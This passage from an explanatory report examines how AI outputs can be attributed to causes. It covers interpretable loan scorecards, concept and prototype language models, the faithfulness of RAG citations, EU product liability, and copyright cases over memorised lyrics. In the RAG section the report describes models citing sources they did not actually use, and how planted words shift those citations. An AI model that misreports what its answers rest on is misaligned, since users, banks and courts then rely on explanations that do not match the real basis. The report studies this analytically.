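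The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to imitations of the model, such as the ones LIME fits, but not to reruns of the model itself. If the bank replaces the arrears with a clean record and the refusal probability falls from 0.8 to 0.7, that drop is a fact about the model, however complicated the model is. But the bank has to guess which changes to try and rerun the model for every applicant, whereas anyone can read a model that is a short list of rules.

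Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and past convictions. On records from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and correcting the data helped much more.

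This evidence does not cover tasks such as answering a customer's letter, for which nobody has written an adequate set of rules. But the grid data included free-text trouble tickets, and the most accurate predictors were still simple models built on features the team constructed. A bank could do something similar by using a language model only to extract facts from the loan file.

### Letting a scorecard decide

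In this design, the language model fills in a form and a short program makes the decision. For the original applicant, the model records two missed payments and four months in the job, and quotes the line of the file that supports each. The program then adds up points from a scorecard, and the bank refuses anyone with 2 or more.

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payment in the past 12 months | 2 |
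| Less than six months in current job | 2 |
| Savings above three months' income | −1 |

With no savings, the applicant has 4 points. Either clearing her arrears or having a longer employment record would, alone, leave her with 2 points. Anyone who reads the card can see that she needs both, which leave-one-out scores would not have shown.

If the bank uses a small decision tree that checks for arrears first and stops if it finds any, the program can record which checks it ran. The bank can then describe the procedure it "actually applied", as the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment requires, without any attribution method. It can also reproduce the decision years later from the completed form, even if the supplier has withdrawn the language model.

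The extraction step remains opaque, but it is much easier to check than a decision because a clerk can, for example, look up the number of missed payments in the file. Keeping the card short also limits mistakes. Rudin points out that if people enter COMPAS's 130 or more factors with a 1% error rate, more than half of all surveys will contain an error. At the same rate, a card with three facts would contain an error in about 3% of files.

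The postcode could still affect the outcome if it changed how the language model read an ambiguous entry, such as a payment that arrived two days late. The bank can remove the postcode before the model reads the file, or swap postcodes and compare the completed forms.

A scorecard ignores every fact that has no line on it. An applicant who missed payments while in hospital gets the same two points as anyone else who missed them. The bank could add a line for whether her explanation is credible, but if the language model filled it in, the model would again be making the part of the decision that is hardest to explain. A loan officer is better placed to make that judgment, and can see from the card what it has already counted. Building a good card also takes skilled analysts, and finding the most accurate short set of rules is a hard computational problem. Rudin thinks this effort costs less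 than a flawed model would when the stakes are high.

### A language model with named concepts

For tasks that do not fit on a form, the bank needs a model that writes the answer itself. The company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to produce attributions along with its text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's paper about it, calls its two conditions of faithfulness agreement and validity. An attribution satisfies the first if

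|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

where Δℓ is the observed change in a token's logit after an intervention, Δ̂ℓ is the change that the scores predict, and ξ is a chosen tolerance. Validity requires that the model met that kind of intervention in training.

Steerling is trained to fill in random tokens that have been replaced with a mask token, so masking the arrears line is a valid change for this model.

Between the last layer and the output, a concept module rewrites the model's internal state as a sum:

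h̄ = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each Kᵢ is a list of numbers that represents one of 33,732 named concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing", and kᵢ is how active that concept is. The Uⱼ represent about 100,000 additional, unnamed concepts that the model learns during training. The remainder, ε, is what the concepts don't capture. Because each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in h̄, it splits exactly into contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder.

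Suppose a "late payment" concept adds 2.5 to the logit for "refuse" and 0.5 to the logit for "approve". Switching it off in the module would reduce the lead of "refuse" over "approve" by 2.0, so at this step the attribution exactly matches the effect of the change. An analyst who looked only at "refuse" would overstate the effect, so she should compare the logits for both answers.

Validity was harder to achieve. After the model's main training, the team tried to steer it by adding a concept's numbers to earlier layers, but roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly they were added. The model's training had not included such changes. The team then included them in a later stage of training, and a language model's rating of how clearly the target concepts appeared in the resulting text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

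The module doesn't show why the "late payment" concept became active. Steerling scores the input tokens to explain that, but it uses integrated gradients, so the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for that method still apply. The team's four interpretability measures all concern concepts, so they don't test whether the input scores predict the effect of masking a token. The bank would do better to mask the line and rerun the model.

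The concepts are also only partly readable. In the final version, they account for 89% of the output by the team's measure, but that figure includes both named and unnamed concepts. A name can also be incomplete, as in the paper's example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. In a loan model, a concept called "stable employment" could likewise carry information about ethnicity. Its score would correctly predict the effect of switching it off, but its name would mislead the reader. Steerling also retrieves training passages that resemble the output, but its developers do not claim that those passages caused it.

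Before instruction training, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven tests, against 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size. Afterwards it averaged 33.6% on six tests, against 27.9% to 55.4% for five such models. That put it about 11% below the other models' average before instruction training and 26% below afterwards, and the bank would be using the instruction-trained version. The other base models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute, which probably explains part of the gap. When the team trained smaller models with and without the concept module, the module reduced performance by a small amount that stayed fixed as scale increased. Dropping the remainder ε would have left nothing outside the concepts, but it hurt performance enough that the team kept ε. The comparison models also date mostly from 2023 and 2024, so a bank would lose much more performance by choosing Steerling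 over a current leading model.

### Predictions made from prototypes

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, tried to tie each prediction more directly to training data. Their design, PRISM, keeps an ordinary transformer but changes the last step. The model compares its internal state z with thousands of learned lists of numbers, called prototypes, and keeps only the few that are most similar. If pᵢ is a prototype, aᵢ its similarity to z, r the part of z that the chosen prototypes do not reproduce, and W the table that converts internal states into logits, then

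logits = Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ) + Wr

so each active prototype adds a known amount to the logit of every possible next token. The largest model has 1.6 billion parameters and, in its main version, uses at most 32 of 16,384 prototypes for each token.

Training also pulls each prototype towards the internal state of a training token, and each token towards its nearest prototype. Without this pull, the prototypes could end up matching no actual text. In a small model trained on children's stories, the pull raised the average similarity between prototypes and their closest tokens from 0.18 to 0.99 and barely changed how well the model predicted text. Given the phrase "it can be fixed with a little", one prototype in such a model favoured "bit", while another favoured "love" and "care" and was linked to training passages about kindness and effort.

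PRISM also speeds up influence functions. The calculation considers only how a training example would change the prototypes, and each training token activates few of them, so the developer can store a short record for each token. On a model with 124 million parameters, searching these records was 470 times faster than EK-FAC. Without the stored records, PRISM was about twice as fast as EK-FAC.

Ley and colleagues have not yet tested PRISM's rankings by retraining. They compared the rankings with EK-FAC's, which overlapped substantially but are themselves approximate. PRISM's calculation also holds the rest of the network fixed. If training on old loan decisions made the earlier layers respond to postcodes, PRISM could miss those decisions, because it would use only the prototypes that those layers activated.

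The prototypes affect the output. When Ley's team suppressed 86 prototypes associated with sexual content and compared 50,000 pairs of generated texts, the average sexual-content rating given by a language model fell from 0.67 to 0.15 out of 2, with almost no change in writing quality. But many prototypes represent what kind of word comes next, such as a year, a currency or the end of a place name. The prototype behind "refuse" might represent only the wording of decision letters, in which case the applicant would learn nothing from it about her arrears.

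The table compares PRISM's average score on seven multiple-choice tests with that of an ordinary model, after both had trained on 10 billion tokens.

| Parameters and training text | Ordinary model | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 44.23% | 42.91% |
| 350 million, FineWeb-Edu | 46.20% | 44.88% |
| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 47.35% | 45.22% |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 48.89% | 48.95% |
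| 1.6 billion, Nemotron-CC | 49.67% | 47.32% |

Guessing would score about 36% on these tests, so the differences are larger than they look. On Nemotron-CC, PRISM's margin over guessing was about a sixth smaller than the ordinary model's, and it needed 50 billion tokens to catch up. Speed is less of a concern, since the largest version trained 97% as fast as the ordinary model. The bank could not simply add prototypes to a model it already has, though, because when the team tried this on the small story model, the prototypes stayed much further from real training text.

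### Answers that cite their sources

Many companies instead use an ordinary model with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection of documents, puts the best matches in the prompt as numbered passages, and asks the model to cite them in its answer. Other systems write the answer first and then look for supporting documents. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) warns that searching afterwards increases the risk that the answer and its sources won't match. Citations found this way also cannot show where the answer came from.

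Even a document that the model cites while writing its answer may support the answer without having caused it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document both supported the answer and caused it. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany and the software retrieves a page stating that it is Berlin. The model might take the answer from the page, or it might produce "Berlin" from its training and then cite the page because it matches, which Wallat's team call post-rationalisation. The text and the citation are identical in both cases. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the faithfulness of citations as a "critical, unverified assumption".

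In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily a model's citation can be changed. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a retrieved plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

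The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of statements across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Three versions of the model trained to search for correct answers did no better overall, which suggests that rewarding right answers does not teach a model to cite what it used.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but their test measures something slightly different. The copied words partly state the answer, so citing the altered passage is somewhat reasonable. A model that answered from memory would also pass whenever its citation did not move. Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. According to Khan and Bhuyan, however, that study counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared. They found that such words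 appear in 60% to 74% of answers even when none were planted, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

Telling the model to use only the retrieved passages may reduce its reliance on memory, but the four models in Khan and Bhuyan's study declined to answer between 15% and 52% of questions under that instruction.

The bank can test a citation by editing the cited document so that it conflicts with what the model may have learned. Suppose the model refuses an applicant with no arrears and four months in her job, citing a lending policy that requires six months. The bank changes the minimum to three months and reruns the file several times. If the refusals turn into approvals, the policy's wording determined the decision. If the model keeps refusing her and citing the policy, something other than that wording caused the refusal, and the citation is now also wrong.

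## Using attributions as evidence in liability and copyright disputes

An attribution helps in a lawsuit only if it is relevant to something the court has to decide. In a product liability case, that includes whether a product defect caused an injury. In a copyright case, it is usually whether someone copied a protected work. Courts can often answer both questions without knowing which facts, components or training examples influenced an output.

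### What an injured person has to prove

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers of software, including AI systems, liable for defects even if they were not at fault. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

The refused loan applicant cannot use it because the Directive compensates people only for death or personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Under recital 24, discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability.

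Suppose instead that a diabetic patient uses an app in which a language model recommends insulin doses. It recommends 12 units when she needed 4, and she ends up in hospital. Under Article 10(1) she has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Her medical records can show that the dose harmed her, so the hard part is connecting the dose to a defect.

She may not have to look inside the model to do that. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court could find that an app recommending a threefold overdose fails this test, whatever caused the recommendation. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

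### Disclosure under Article 9

Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose more evidence. She would want the log of her session, the exact version of the model and the results of the company's safety tests. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may attend a hearing. It can also require the manufacturer to present complex material in an understandable form.

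It's less clear whether she can obtain an attribution that nobody has produced yet. Recital 42 extends disclosure to documents the defendant must create by "compiling or classifying the available evidence". A list of every dose above 10 units would fit that description. But rerunning the model with a different glucose reading creates new evidence, so the manufacturer could refuse.

National drafts already differ on this point. According to Inside Privacy, Denmark's would expressly let courts order new documents that organise existing information, while Finland's would let such orders cover only how existing evidence is presented. The patient could instead argue that the archived model is itself evidence and request access to it for her own expert.

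### When the court presumes a defect or a causal link

Article 10 then relieves her of part of the burden of proof. The court must presume that the product was defective if

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence,
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of damage, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

Recital 46 applies the second condition to products that lack legally required logging. A missing log could therefore help the claimant, although the AI Act will not require logs from AI in medical devices until August 2028. Once she establishes a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused her injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury.

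Article 10(4) matters most for AI. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, she only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. Recital 48 gives the example of a link that she could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". She doesn't have to prove that the difficulties exist or explain which features of the system create them, so she doesn't need to commission a circuit trace.

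### What the manufacturer needs to rebut the presumption

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions but may need an attribution to do so. Suppose the alleged defect is a software update. On the patient's data, the app recommends the overdose in 6% of runs with the update and 2% without it. The formula from the opening section gives a probability of necessity of at least 0.67. This would probably count as likely, though it may not meet the high degree of probability that many national courts normally require.

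If the old version had recommended the overdose in 5.9% of runs, the manufacturer might argue that the update made no difference. But the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0.02 to 1, because two versions can make a rare mistake equally often but on entirely different runs. To support its argument, the manufacturer would have to replay the patient's session on the old version with the recorded random numbers, and the result could still depend on how the sampler orders the tokens. It would also be admitting that the old version was nearly as dangerous.

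Alternatively, the manufacturer could blame the input. If the model recommends 4 units when an engineer corrects the glucose reading, the wrong reading was a but-for cause. But this may not help the manufacturer much, because a third party's contribution, such as a hacker's interference with the reading, does not reduce its liability for a defective product. Users may also be entitled to expect an app that flags an implausible reading. If the patient entered the wrong number herself, the court can reduce her compensation only if she was negligent.

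Attribution is more useful in disputes between companies. If the app's developer bought the model from a supplier and the model was a defective component, the patient can claim the full amount from either company. Under Article 11(1)(f), however, the supplier is not liable if the defect came from the app's design or the developer's instructions. To test this, the supplier's expert could rerun the session with a different prompt template and see whether the output still contains the overdose.

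### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

By June 2026, only Hungary had adopted its implementing law, and ten other member states had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Directives bind states, so a claimant in a country that misses the deadline cannot simply rely on Article 10 against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as possible.

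The national laws may also lead to different results. Jones Day reports that Sweden regards the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice, although recital 48 says they are meant to avoid this. The Directive doesn't define "plausibility" or "excessive difficulties", so courts will have to decide how much a claimant must show.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have been more relevant to the loan applicant. It covered fault-based claims under national law, and under certain conditions courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that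 the AI Act was enough. For now, an applicant who sues the bank for discrimination has to rely on other laws and may have to prove for herself that the postcode affected the decision.

### How courts have linked outputs to protected works

Copyright owners usually object to two separate acts: copying a work to train a model and producing an output that contains the work. The clearest rulings on outputs come from Munich, where the German collecting society GEMA has won two cases at first instance.

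In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training, and parts of them appeared in answers to very simple prompts. According to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, the court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex, and the overlap too extensive, to be a coincidence. Because the court did not require GEMA to locate a definable piece of data inside the model (Conventus Law, *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court*), a circuit trace would have added little to such a case.

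The longer the matching passage, the stronger the evidence that the model had seen the song. As a rough illustration, suppose a model that had never seen the song gave each successive word of the real lyrics a probability of 0.3. It would reproduce five words in a row about once in 400 attempts, but 50 words only about once in 10²⁶.

The second case concerned the music generator Suno. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) describes the evidence behind the judgment of 31 July 2026. GEMA prompted the model with the title, lyrics and musical style of six songs, repeated the prompts between 4 and 176 times, and submitted the outputs most similar to the originals. Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the songs. After comparing the music, the court found that the model had memorised them.

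The best of many attempts is acceptable evidence that a model *can* reproduce a song, but a coincidental match becomes more likely as the number of attempts grows. In the calculation above, a model that was not trained on the song would still have about a 35% chance of matching five given words at least once in 176 attempts, though matching fifty would remain practically impossible. A claimant with only a short match can address the possibility of coincidence by reporting how many attempts she made and by running similar prompts for comparable songs that the developer did not train on.

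Suno also argued that GEMA was responsible for the outputs because it wrote the prompts. The court rejected this and attributed the outputs to "systemic causes", including the training data and the model's architecture. An input attribution might well have given the song title in the prompt a high score, since another title would probably have produced another tune. A high score would still be consistent with the ruling, because the prompt and the training data can both be but-for causes. The court had to decide which party was legally responsible, and it held that Suno controlled the reproduction.

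Neither ruling is final. An appeal against the first was pending in August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026).

### Getty Images and the question of storage

In November 2025, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' main copyright claim against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court decided a different question from the one in the Munich rulings, which lawyers often contrast with this result. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that Getty had dropped its claims about training, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and its claims about outputs. The remaining question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported.

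Getty argued that Stability AI's model was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have been an infringement, but it did not claim that the model stored its photographs. According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a key question for the appeal is whether something must contain a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 10 November 2026. If it decides that storage is necessary, future claimants will need evidence about a model's contents. Getting the model to reproduce a photograph would be much more persuasive than an influence score, which doesn't show that the model contains anything recognisable.

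### When nobody can show that the work was used

In Like Company v Google, a Hungarian publisher claims that Google used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. The non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (November 2026) advised the Court of Justice not to answer the Hungarian court's questions about training, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on the articles.

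Training-data attribution could not easily have filled this gap, because it requires the training data, and anyone who has that data can check directly whether it contains the articles.

The publisher is better placed to challenge the chatbot's use of web searches. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar considered that Gemini had presumably used the articles to answer users' questions, and advised that retrieving and reusing press articles in this way can infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances. Retrieval logs can show which articles were fetched for a particular answer. A court can then compare the article with the answer, without having to find out how much the article influenced the model.

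### The leading American cases

US courts have mostly considered whether copying for training is fair use, an exception to copyright. In February 2025, a federal judge in Delaware ruled that the start-up Ross Intelligence had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes (short summaries of legal points) from the Westlaw database (Legal Tech Monitor, *Federal Judge Rules Legal Research Startup ROSS Infringed Westlaw's Copyrights*, 2025). Ross had trained its search tool on questions that lawyers wrote using the headnotes.

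To establish copying, the judge compared each question with the headnote and with the court opinion that the headnote summarised. If the question resembled the headnote more closely than the opinion, this was strong evidence that the lawyer had copied the headnote. Including the opinion addressed a common problem in text matching, which is that matching words could have come from another source. However, the comparison concerned the training data, and Ross's tool did not generate text. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court heard the case on 11 June 2026, so anyone citing the ruling should check whether it still stands.

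Two rulings from June 2025 concerned books. In Bartz v Anthropic, the authors did not allege that the model's answers to users infringed their copyright. The judge held that training was fair use but keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each book on an agreed list, regardless of how much the book had influenced the model. In Kadrey v Meta, Meta's expert tried to make the company's models repeat the authors' books and never got more than about 50 words. Meta won, largely because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market.

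### Claims of diffuse influence

If a songwriter's catalogue made a generated song slightly more probable, but the song contains none of her melodies or lyrics, even a perfectly accurate influence score would probably not win her case. Copyright protects a work's expression, not its style or general ideas, so she would still have to point to something recognisable in the output. If her complaint is that the developer copied her songs for training, that copying took place whether or not it affected this output.

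Influence might matter more once a court has found infringement and must calculate damages. In the Suno case, the Munich court discussed how difficult this could be, because the extent of the infringement and the harm is uncertain. An expert could propose dividing the income from an output among the works that influenced it. But if the training data contains the original song and ten cover versions, a method that removes one work at a time could assign almost no credit to any of the eleven, while Shapley values would divide the credit among them.

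### Licences that pay according to influence

A few licensing schemes already use attribution. In September 2025, the Swedish collecting society STIM launched a licence that allows AI companies to train on its members' music in return for payment. Licensees have to use third-party attribution software, initially Sureel's, to trace outputs to the works that influenced them. Other licences don't need attribution. GEMA, for example, now offers curated training datasets, which it can charge for without analysing individual outputs.

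STIM's decision to require the software does not show how accurate it is. To judge that, STIM's members would need to know how often the software finds songs that a tester has planted in the training data, and whether its scores predict what happens when a model trains without a given catalogue. They should also ask whether it measures influence or only musical similarity, because earlier tests on text found that the most influential documents are often not the most similar ones.

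Royalty payments can tolerate more error in each attribution score than a court judgment about one output, because random errors average out over many outputs. Suppose the random error in a song's score on a single output is ten times the true value. If the errors are independent, averaging over a million outputs reduces the error to 10/√1,000,000, or 1% of the true value. But averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, so if the method underrates quiet piano music by 20%, its composers lose 20% of their royalties every year. It also doesn't remove errors caused by the random seed of a training run, because all the outputs come from the same model.

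### Expert evidence in American courts

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's testimony. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling the expert must show that the expert's opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. In Daubert (1993), the Supreme Court suggested asking whether the method has been tested, whether it has passed peer review, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. The table applies some of these questions to the four families of methods.

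| Method | How to test it in the case | What is known about its errors | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution by rerunning | Repeat the change on the same model | The expert can calculate the sampling error | The altered file was unrealistic, or two facts mattered jointly |
| Circuit tracing | Alter the named components and rerun | No general error rate; analysts' choices can change the result | Another competent analyst would name different components |
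| Training-data attribution | Retrain without the named examples | Results range from near guessing to good, depending on the method and the output | The score answers a different question from the but-for test |
| Agent replay | Redraw the step many times | The expert can calculate the sampling error, but tests on real regulated systems are lacking | A different treatment of randomness would blame a different step |

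Evidence from rerunning the input has the best chance of being admitted, because the opposing expert can repeat the reruns and the calculation is ordinary statistics. The evidence for circuit tracing and training-data attribution comes largely from other models and tasks. An error rate measured on GPT-2 is weak evidence of the error rate on the bank's model, so the expert would have to test the method on the system in dispute. Her conclusion must also match what she measured. If she has shown that suppressing some neurons makes "refuse" less likely, she can tell the jury that, but a judge could stop her from testifying that the applicant's postcode caused the refusal.

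None of the copyright rulings described above relied on an influence score, a circuit or an agent replay, so they offer little guidance on how a judge would treat such evidence. In much of continental Europe, judges weigh expert evidence themselves instead of screening it for a jury, and the same weaknesses would affect how much they trust it.

A proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would apply Rule 702's reliability standards to machine-generated evidence that a party presents without an expert. On the normal timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027. Suppose the bank tried to prove why the loan was refused by submitting the model's own statement that the arrears were the reason. The bank would probably have to show that such statements are reliable, which is difficult when leading models do only slightly better than chance at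 reporting what influenced them. The rule would be unlikely to affect generated lyrics in a copyright case, because they are submitted as the alleged copy and nobody is relying on them to be accurate.

### Reasons for companies not to look

A manufacturer that investigates its own model may create evidence against itself. If the insulin app's developer traces a series of overdoses to a batch of faulty training examples, Article 9 may oblige it to disclose the results. If it withholds them, the court must presume a defect. The presumption does not apply to an analysis the company never ran, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to advise against running one.

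Copyright gives developers a similar incentive. A database of gradient sketches covering every training passage would help a developer answer questions about its model's outputs, but it could also help a publisher find out which works the developer copied. Making the training data publicly searchable exposes the developer even more directly. Outsiders cannot run most of these methods on a closed model, so the developer often decides whether anyone can.

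Under the European Union's product liability rules, where national law keeps the "development risk" defence, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under Recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the manufacturer actually knew. If a published attribution method would have revealed the faulty examples, the developer cannot use this defence just because it ignored the method.

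A manufacturer can still have its lawyers commission the analysis and present the result only if it is favourable, because recital 42 allows courts to protect legally privileged material. Any duty on experts to disclose their other analyses should therefore cover the manufacturer's analyses too. Sharing the tools can also benefit the manufacturer. If it gives the patient's expert the complete log and working access to the archived model, it can argue that proving the defect is no longer excessively difficult and that the patient must therefore meet the ordinary standard of proof.
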